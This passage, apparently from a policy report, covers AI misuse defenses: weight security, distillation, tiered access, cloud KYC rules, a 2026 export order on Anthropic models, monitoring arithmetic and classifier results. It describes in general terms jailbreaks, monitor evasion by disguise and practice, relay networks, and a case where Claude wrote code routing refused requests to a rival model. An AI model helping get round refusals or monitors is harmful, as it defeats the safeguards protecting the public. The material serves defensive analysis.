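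### What security costs

Every level above SL2 makes research slower. Researchers need to run models, alter them and examine their inner workings, and tight security makes them get approval or work through a restricted interface. Interviewees in RAND's study disagreed strongly over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Interfaces that let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them would reduce the conflict between security and research, but they would first have to be built.

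A company that pays these costs alone falls behind competitors that don't. According to AI Lab Watch, this is why companies aren't planning for SL5, and strong security requires them to act together. Coordination is hard because a company has no simple way to prove its security level to its rivals, so each can reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. The site supports SL5 partly because theft would speed up a race and leave developers less time to make AI safe. That concern is considerably smaller if AI always obeys.

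Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. At SL4 a company blocks third-party access, treats details of its weight protection as sensitive, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. These rules are sensible protection against spies, but they also give the company grounds to turn away independent researchers who need more than a customer's access to test its safeguards. Even if misuse were the only catastrophic risk, outsiders would want to know whether the filters work and how the company's leaders use the model, and secrecy makes both harder to check.

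### Ways round weight security

An attacker can sometimes use a model without stealing its weights. A letter from the Office of Representative Latta mentions that unauthorized users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems after Anthropic had limited it to selected defenders. This wasn't weight theft, as the letter points out, but it was still a failure to restrict the model's abilities to those defenders.

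Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Z.AI (Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) had distilled billions of tokens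 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

Some of the dates in the advisory can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, which may explain the error. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't undermine the general charge, which American companies had already made.

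Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. The requests go through the developer's own service, so refusals and filters still apply, and the copy learns only from the answers the original gave. General skill at reasoning and coding may still carry over to harmful tasks, and the new model's owner decides which safeguards it has. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals but let their makers strip out security measures, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

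Distillation is hard to detect because each account can look fairly ordinary. Lawfare cites Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could generate. Limits on each account, one of the SL3 measures, would therefore catch little, so developers have to look for patterns across many accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share such information with each other and with cloud providers, and that they subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that this can include moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

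Someone with enough computing power can also steal the methods for building a model instead of the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power to match a leader's performance, and stealing the newer methods would remove that disadvantage.

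These insights are much harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated those involving people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Their five insight security levels depend mainly on compartmentalization, meaning that each person knows only what their job requires. The two lowest levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification and programs to detect disloyal staff. The top two may require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company that wanted to keep its methods from a determined state might therefore need the travel limits that Kapoor and Narayanan asked about.

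Protecting insights does little directly against weak attackers, because a terrorist cell that learned a better training method would still lack the chips to use it. The indirect danger is that a well-funded company could use stolen methods to build a strong model and then publish the weights.

Protecting weights from theft does not stop others from developing models independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models, though nobody has established by how much. But the committee also says that American companies are adopting Chinese models partly because they perform near the frontier, and a developer that close could probably keep improving on its own. It also needs less computing power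 each year to match a given model.

### Which attackers better security stops

Better security is more likely to stop criminal gangs and terrorist groups than any other attackers. SL3 should prevent them from stealing model weights, and companies can reach it with existing measures. It is therefore the most urgent level for any company whose model could help such groups cause a catastrophe, even though the protection lasts only until an equivalent open-weight model is released.

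The value of security against states depends on the difference between what they can steal and what they can build. China's companies are already close to the frontier, so theft would gain them some months. A state with skilled hackers and no leading AI industry would gain more, though it can also use open-weight models, which narrow the gap. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, according to RAND. SL4 probably offers the best return against a state like that, since its best teams might have higher priorities than stealing a model. SL5 is worth the cost if a few months' monopoly on a capability could decide a war or allow a catastrophic attack. Planning the buildings and hardware for SL5 now keeps the option open and costs much less than running a company at that level today.

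Security protects much less against the developer's own government. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign power acting in secret, and RAND warns that securing weights will be far harder for companies in a country whose intelligence services use the power of the state at home. Security also cannot stop company leaders and others with authorized access from misusing the model without taking it. It has no effect on attackers who open an account, which for most of them is far easier than stealing a model.

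## Deciding who may use dangerous capabilities

If a developer gives every account the same model, it must either withhold advanced virology from vaccine researchers or offer it to terrorists as well. Tiered access avoids this choice by giving everyone most of the model's capabilities and reserving the dangerous ones for people who have proved who they are.

The approach grew out of structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, distinguished two kinds of control that developers keep over an AI system when they offer it this way. Use controls limit what people may do with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits, which is much easier if the system runs on the developer's servers. A developer that runs the model itself can also give people different permissions and withdraw them later. In practice, tiered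 access has four steps:

1. The developer sorts the model's capabilities by how much harm they could do.
2. It decides what proof of identity, affiliation or purpose a user needs for each group of capabilities.
3. It checks each request or answer against the proof that the user has given.
4. It reviews how people use their access and withdraws it from those who abuse it.

Access tiers should depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. This risk falls as open-weight models catch up, so developers need to loosen tiers as well as tighten them.

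The invented attack chain, in which free access to the AI raised expected successes from one to four, gives a rough idea of what vetting could achieve. Suppose vetting keeps out 950 of the 1,000 attackers and 50 get through, some with false papers and some with real ones. The expected number is then 1.15, so vetting has removed 95 percent of the increase. This assumes the 50 are no more capable than the rest, which is doubtful. Someone with a genuine post in a virology laboratory has the equipment and practical skill for the later steps, though they need the AI's teaching least.

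### Checking the user as well as the answer

As with the phishing email, a request's content often doesn't show whether it is harmful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can split a request that any model would refuse into a series of such questions. The model can look for signs of who is asking, but it has only the user's text, and the user may be lying.

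Wybitul proposes getting the missing information from outside the conversation. The model begins to answer, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, decides whether the answer belongs to a risk category such as advanced virology. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the verification required for that category. Developers would publish the requirements so that researchers could get credentials in advance. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

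The first version would have only two tiers. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would need an email address at a recognized organization and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for it. An outside identity-verification company would do the checking. If a classifier labeled an answer high-risk with high confidence and the user was unverified, the system would refuse and explain which verification was missing. If the classifier's confidence was low, the model would keep answering while the system logged more detail for later review. Verified users would get their answers, and the system would log them.

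The rule for uncertain cases is a weak point because it lets borderline requests through, and an attacker who splits up a request tries to make each piece look harmless or borderline. A stricter rule would stop more attackers but also more students, who ask questions like the one about surface proteins, which an immunology textbook answers.

Another difficulty is that developers usually use a smaller, faster model as the classifier, and a user can sometimes get the larger model to write in a way that the smaller one doesn't recognize as dangerous. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the main model with a technique called gradient routing. During training, whatever the model learns from advanced virology texts would go into a small module with its own gate. The model would have to open the gate to use that knowledge, which would trigger the check on the user. Gradient routing has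 shown promise in small models, but Wybitul acknowledges that it still needs testing in large ones, so the "will solve" in the title is premature.

### Having institutions vouch for scientists

Checking outputs is even harder for AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Nobody can reliably predict from a new sequence whether it would be dangerous, and software that looks for similarity to known pathogens will miss a truly novel one. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore relies mainly on checking the user. It borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities and then monitor their transactions.

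A researcher who wanted to use such a tool would apply through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity and vouch for the project, and the organization hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust. The host would turn away anyone on government sanctions or terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. It would set stricter requirements for riskier tools, so a small protein model might be available to most research institutions, while a model that designs whole genomes would be available only to those with a record of strong oversight. Independent researchers could apply through a sponsoring institution, which would risk its own standing if they misbehaved.

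The host would then screen the tool's output. If a sequence resembled part of a virus, the host would check the researcher's stated purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could continue, while someone who had claimed to be analyzing mitochondrial genomes would face a closer review. The host would also look for suspicious patterns over time, and a person would review each case before anyone lost access. Institutions that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all their staff. Hosts would share their lists of banned users so that those users couldn't switch to another tool.

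Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts could start vetting users immediately through their terms of service, without a new law. Laboratories already do something similar under the US Federal Select Agent Program, in which the government decides which pathogens to control and which people to bar, and registered institutions manage daily access. Federal funders could later make vetting a condition of research grants.

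The banking analogy is less reassuring than Feldman and colleagues suggest. They note that payment systems handle huge volumes despite identity checks, but this shows that customers tolerate the checks, not that the checks stop money launderers. They concede that a state could set up a front institution, that a patient insider with real credentials would be hard to catch, and that their scheme cannot cover open-weight tools. They also leave appeals to each host. If hosts share their lists, this is a serious gap, because one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of the whole field.

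### Knowing who rents the computers

An attacker can avoid these checks by running a downloaded model on rented computers, so some proposals would require cloud companies to verify customers' identities before serving them, under what are called know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require this for customers who use enough computing power to develop frontier models. Unlike a company that sells chips, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

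The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They would also have had to report when foreign customers used their computers to train large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The rule would have applied to foreign resellers too, and would have let the commerce secretary prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

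The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until the end of April 2024. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal rested on two executive orders, a January 2021 order on malicious hacking and an October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text.

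Even if finalized, the rule would have revealed little about most attackers. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long. Thousands of chips rented for months probably mean a large training run, so the check could reveal a foreign company or state building a powerful model. But someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and asks it about pathogens needs only a few chips for a short time, and looks like any other small customer. The rule would also have missed the foreign owners of a business if five partners held 20 percent each, below the ownership threshold, and none controlled the business in some other way.

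### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to two AI models by nationality, and as a result nobody could use them.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report.

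On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

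The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An online service may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. An American on holiday in Rome could legally use Fable 5, while a Canadian working in Chicago on a visa could not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed documents from an enormous number of people that evening. Letting in one foreigner by mistake risked a penalty, whereas by shutting out every American the company would lose only money and goodwill. It switched off both models for everyone. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the order tantamount to a blanket ban.

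Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had carried out the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers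 considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The order's legal basis was also shaky. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that three advisory opinions saying so were still on the department's website. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet his order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology, and a Fable user never sees the weights or code. The government's best reply is probably that users can copy the model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers that export rules don't treat giving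 a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person could, with much work, reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, became available again first. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organizations regained access. Officials could approve these organizations because they were few and already known, but could not do the same for the public users of Fable 5.

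Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. The order had kept Fable 5 from everyone for more than two weeks, and the main technical result was a better filter, which Anthropic could have built while the model stayed available.

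### Privacy, exclusion and power

Vetting requires developers or their contractors to hold identity documents, and monitoring requires them to keep records of what people asked. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that the change had real downsides with customers. A database linking named scientists to their questions about pathogens would be a valuable target for thieves. Using a separate company to verify identities, as Wybitul proposes, would at least keep the identity documents separate from the conversations.

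Institutional vouching favors people who belong to well-known institutions. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone without an affiliation to use tools that can design a pandemic pathogen, and they are probably right about those tools. Requiring an affiliation is harder to justify for a general model that answers questions about antibodies. A university in a poor country may do serious research without having a formal biosafety committee or any relationship with an American host. Its scientists would look to that host much like the customers of a front institution. They need a cheap way to qualify, perhaps through sponsorship by a partner university or a regional body that hosts agree to trust.

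Restricting access also sends excluded users to other models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that restrictions could push countries in the Global South further toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export control risk, according to Lawfare. If excluded users move to models whose safeguards anyone can remove, the restriction may enlarge the market for the models attackers prefer. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, argues that the order also hurt people defending computer systems, whom early access is supposed to help.

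RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Under an executive order from June 2, developers can voluntarily show the US government their strongest models before release, but a classified threshold determines which models the arrangement covers. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives officials published legal powers to examine models. RUSI also notes that trusted status could be commercially valuable and that each company negotiates alone, which gives developers reasons not to resist. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if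 they don't take the voluntary route.

Officials and executives who control access could reserve the best hacking model for friendly agencies and companies while denying it to an opposition party that needs to secure its own computers. Published criteria, an expiry date for each restriction and a right of appeal to someone outside the company or agency wouldn't prevent favoritism, but they would give those denied access a basis for challenging the decision in court.

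## Detecting and stopping misuse by users

Identity checks miss attackers who have genuine credentials, and most AI services ask ordinary users for little more than an email address. A developer that hosts its own model therefore also has to detect misuse as it happens.

### From refusal to the police

The first defense is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of its training data. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed removing virology and synthetic biology from the main model's training data. Customers who needed those subjects could use a second model, at perhaps five times the price, after submitting a document such as a passport.

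Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. An input filter scores the request before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both usually check one conversation at a time. Account-level monitoring covers everything a customer has asked over days or weeks, so it can detect a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking questions.

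None of these programs can establish what a user intends, so people review the most suspicious cases. Greenblatt suggests that specialists read between 0.1 and 1 percent of the queries to the biology model, plus a random sample. If the model received a million queries a day, 0.1 percent would be 1,000. At five minutes each, reading them would take 83 hours and require about ten full-time reviewers with scientific training.

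If a reviewer finds evidence of a planned attack, the company can close the user's account and report them to the police. Greenblatt would report them to the FBI. He would also ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, and consider suing them for breach of contract. Unlike a filter, which withholds a single answer, a ban prevents the user from getting any more answers unless they get around it. An arrest also keeps the attacker from using another company's model.

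### How many queries an attack takes

Monitoring can miss most harmful queries and still catch nearly every attacker. Greenblatt supposes that an amateur needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice to make a biological weapon, and simplifies this to 100 queries. He also supposes that the monitor catches each harmful query only 5 percent of the time. An attacker succeeds only by escaping 100 times in a row:

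share of attackers caught = 1 − (1 − chance of catching each query)^(number of queries) = 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 percent

This depends heavily on the number of queries. The table shows results for fewer queries and for a case in which 5 percent of attackers use a disguise that always gets past the monitor.

| Queries needed | Attackers caught | Of 200 attackers, how many finish | How many finish if 5% are invisible |
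|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 1 | 11 |
| 30 | 78.5% | 43 | 51 |
| 10 | 40% | 120 | 124 |

Greenblatt concedes that his plan would have serious problems if between one and 30 very good answers were enough to make an attack much easier. He doubts that they would be, but says this might be a key point of disagreement. The question matters more now than in 2024, because one instruction to an AI agent can set off an hour of work, so an attacker probably needs fewer separate requests. However, a monitor can also check each step the agent takes.

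The 5 percent detection rate also has to account for the human reviewer's mistakes. If the monitor flags 5 percent of harmful queries but the reviewer recognizes only half of those as dangerous, the share of attackers caught over 100 queries falls to 92 percent, and 16 of the 200 attackers finish without being caught.

The last column of the table matters most for a developer deciding what to improve. A disguise that works once will probably work again, so the monitor doesn't get a fresh chance with every query, as multiplying the chances together assumes. Doubling the catch rate to 10 percent per query would stop practically all of the visible attackers but none of the ten invisible ones. Beyond a certain point, the developer gains more by looking for blind spots than by making the monitor more sensitive to attacks it already detects.

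To deal with many attackers, Greenblatt proposes a tripwire. If more than three FBI investigations into suspected bioweapon builders were open at once, the company would have to shut the biology service or make its monitoring substantially more reliable. This also helps against attackers the monitoring misses, because detected attackers are a sign that there may be undetected ones. If attackers arrive one after another and the service closes at the fourth investigation, an average of 0.24 attackers get through first, even with the 5 percent blind spot. The tripwire helps much less if the attackers all arrive in the same week, or if the company is reluctant to close a profitable service because of four suspects. Reviewers also have to be quick, since a user can ask 100 questions in an afternoon, so Greenblatt would pause accounts that had many queries waiting for review.

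### Cybercrime and volume

Before AI, thousands or tens of thousands of people already hacked for pay. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to add to the harm mainly by making hackers' labor cheaper, unless it became vastly better at hacking than they are. He guessed that a company could keep the damage below $100 million by letting through no more than 100,000 criminal queries, which works out to $1,000 per query. Missing a few hundred queries would be tolerable in cybercrime, but it could be disastrous in biology.

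Misuse that takes many queries also gives a company time to react. The company can estimate how much crime its model is assisting and tighten the rules, for example by requiring identification, once the total passes some limit. But if it catches 5 percent of harmful queries and bans the account each time, an account lasts 20 harmful queries on average. At that rate, 100,000 harmful queries would use up about 5,000 accounts, a modest obstacle for criminals who can open accounts in bulk. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of bans doesn't show how many such accounts it missed.

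Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the clearest recent example of harm by volume, a fraud in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on over 20 dating apps. The personalities sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that the studio was charging people who thought they had met someone real. A filter that examines conversations one by one has little chance of catching this.

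Greenblatt's assumption about hacking has held up less well. Anthropic describes a criminal whose AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. A company that waits for misuse to add up before acting may be too late to stop an operation that fast.

### Whether attackers can fool the monitors too

Greenblatt was replying to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that AI safety researchers should put more effort into adversarial robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. O'Gara objected to relying on monitors because they are AI models too. Researchers had spent a decade publishing defenses that other researchers soon broke, and systems for detecting attacks had fared no better. An attacker who can jailbreak the main model may be able to use the same skills to get a harmful query past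 the monitor.

The alternative is for people to read every query, and O'Gara estimated the cost. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks ten questions a day sends 300 queries a month. At 15 seconds per query, reading them costs $6.25 if reviewers earn $5 an hour and $18.75 if they earn $15. An automated monitor that discarded 99 percent of queries would remove nearly all of this expense, but it would be safe only if attackers couldn't get their queries into the discarded 99 percent.

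Greenblatt agreed that more robust models would help considerably, but he thought 2023's models were robust enough because an attacker has to beat several monitors at once without practice. Some monitors would see only the request and others only the answer, and the company could vary which ones it used. Users wouldn't learn that they had failed until they lost their accounts. He proposed testing this by giving biologists and AI experts a general description of the defenses and seeing whether they could make 50 varied bioterrorism queries without almost certainly getting caught.

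O'Gara accepted that the monitors of the time could probably catch 5 percent of harmful queries while flagging only 0.1 percent of innocent ones. He worried that new kinds of attack, especially those using images, would make this harder, and pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole scheme.

Greenblatt's argument is the stronger one for a single attacker with a single account, but his plan is weaker against people who can practice. When a filter blocks an answer, the user learns immediately that the attempt failed, which silent monitoring would not reveal. Greenblatt recognized this drawback, but a company can hardly let a dangerous answer through to keep its monitoring secret. Cheap replacement accounts also make practice easier, and the more attackers can practice, the more valuable O'Gara's robustness research becomes.

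### What filters achieve and what they cost

The most detailed public evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about. For example, users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations of both kinds, which the researchers translated, rephrased and used to train an input filter and an output filter. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the filters.

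Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a filter on the great majority of questions in a subject. Suppose someone needs ten detailed answers and has a 60 percent chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent, they have only a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten. With a universal jailbreak, someone who gets one answer will almost certainly get the rest.

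Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a method that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. No submitted method produced all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

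A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was practical. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to under 5 percent, while refusing an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and using 23.7 percent more computing power. But those success rates came from automated tests, and the paid testers had attacked only the prototype. Anthropic had not yet shown that a single filter could have both the prototype's record against paid testers and the later version's practicality. According to Anthropic, participants in a bounty program on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

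*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation the filters need by checking conversations in two stages. A probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal activity while it writes, checks every conversation with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, which considers the question and answer together because an answer can look innocent by itself. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

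The new system adds roughly 1 percent to the computing power needed to run the model, about 3.5 percent of what the previous filters used. In a month of silent trials on real traffic, it would have refused one in 2,000 queries. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, a method that worked on more than five of eight target questions. None found a method that got the model to answer all eight with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Real attackers could hardly make that many attempts unnoticed unless they had a large supply of accounts.

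Cunningham and colleagues also provide some support for Greenblatt's combination of monitors. The probe and the larger classifier made more independent mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, so combining them stopped more attacks. The mistakes were still not fully independent, and Cunningham and colleagues don't measure how many attackers would escape both.

Expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts need has risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Several hours of expert work would put off most amateurs, but a state or a well-funded group could easily manage it, and an expert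 can pass a finished jailbreak to people who couldn't have found it. Filters therefore need quick repairs as well as good initial tests. Greenblatt suggests an automated system that collects new jailbreaks from online forums, tests them and uses them to retrain the monitors, with a person approving each change.

Some users are wrongly refused more often than the average rate suggests. A biology filter will almost never block questions about recipes or tax returns, but Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Cancer researchers and vaccine designers could face far more than one wrong refusal in 2,000.

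### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that customers may have used its products for biological weapons development. The report describes five biological cases without naming the institutions or countries.

| Work | What the biology filter did |
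|---|---|
| Grant application for research on making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
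| Collection of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them, mainly for painkillers | Largely let it through, by design |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research program | Largely let it through, by design |

The filter was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so it wasn't designed to detect experts working on new toxins. Like Wybitul, Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate beneficial research from harmful research, and it wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

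Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The users' secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons program, because all five were in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and had to disguise themselves whatever they were working on. The chikungunya research was more suspicious, since the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute. Some participants may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program in which most of the thousands of scientists believed their research was basic or defensive.

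Anthropic said it banned the toxin and venom researchers because they had evaded its regional restrictions. A scientist in Boston who sent the same requests might still have an account. Location gave the company a convenient rule to enforce when the content of the conversations was inconclusive, but it does little to separate dangerous from useful biology.

In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not think its findings show that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. Outsiders can't check the cases without names or transcripts, and the conclusion favors the trusted-user programs Anthropic already wants to run. Still, the company published several failures of its own safeguards, which makes its account more believable.

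Two of the biological cases involved resellers. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent their traffic through American servers. The platform used a service that kept no record of conversations, which hid the researchers' work from review. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour.

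Such relays undermine account-level monitoring because a dozen people's questions appear to come from one customer with unusually varied interests, and an identity check identifies the reseller at best. The bird flu researcher did not need a shared account and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave this researcher mostly clerical help, but Greenblatt hoped to catch an attacker within 100 queries.

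### Sharing warnings between companies

The developers of the platform behind the chikungunya request also set it up to send questions to a competitor's model when they expected Claude to refuse. Claude wrote much of the later code for this, because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, helped take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

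Bans could stop far more attackers if companies shared them. Suppose five companies offer equally good models, each catches 5 percent of harmful queries and bans the user, and an attacker needs 100 answers in total. If the companies don't warn each other, the attacker can move to the next one after each ban and continue from the same point, and about 44 percent of such attackers would finish. If the first ban applied at all five companies, only 0.6 percent would. The 44 percent figure also applies to a single company that lets a banned user return under four new names.

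Warnings work best when they identify something an attacker can't easily replace, such as a payment network or a set of relay servers rather than an email address. Companies can also share descriptions of a method, without passing on customers' conversations, so that others can test their own filters against it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a routine in which investigators trace who is behind an account where the evidence allows, ban it, improve the filters, and share what they have learned with governments and other partners when relevant. But the company decides whether to share a warning, and a rival has to be willing to act on it.

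Referring users to the police has limits too. The FBI can investigate a would-be bioterrorist in Ohio, but it can't easily arrest a scientist working for a foreign government. A company can usually do no more than withdraw its help from such users, and sometimes that comes too late. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local computers with other AI models and no longer needed Claude.

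## Deciding when model weights may be published

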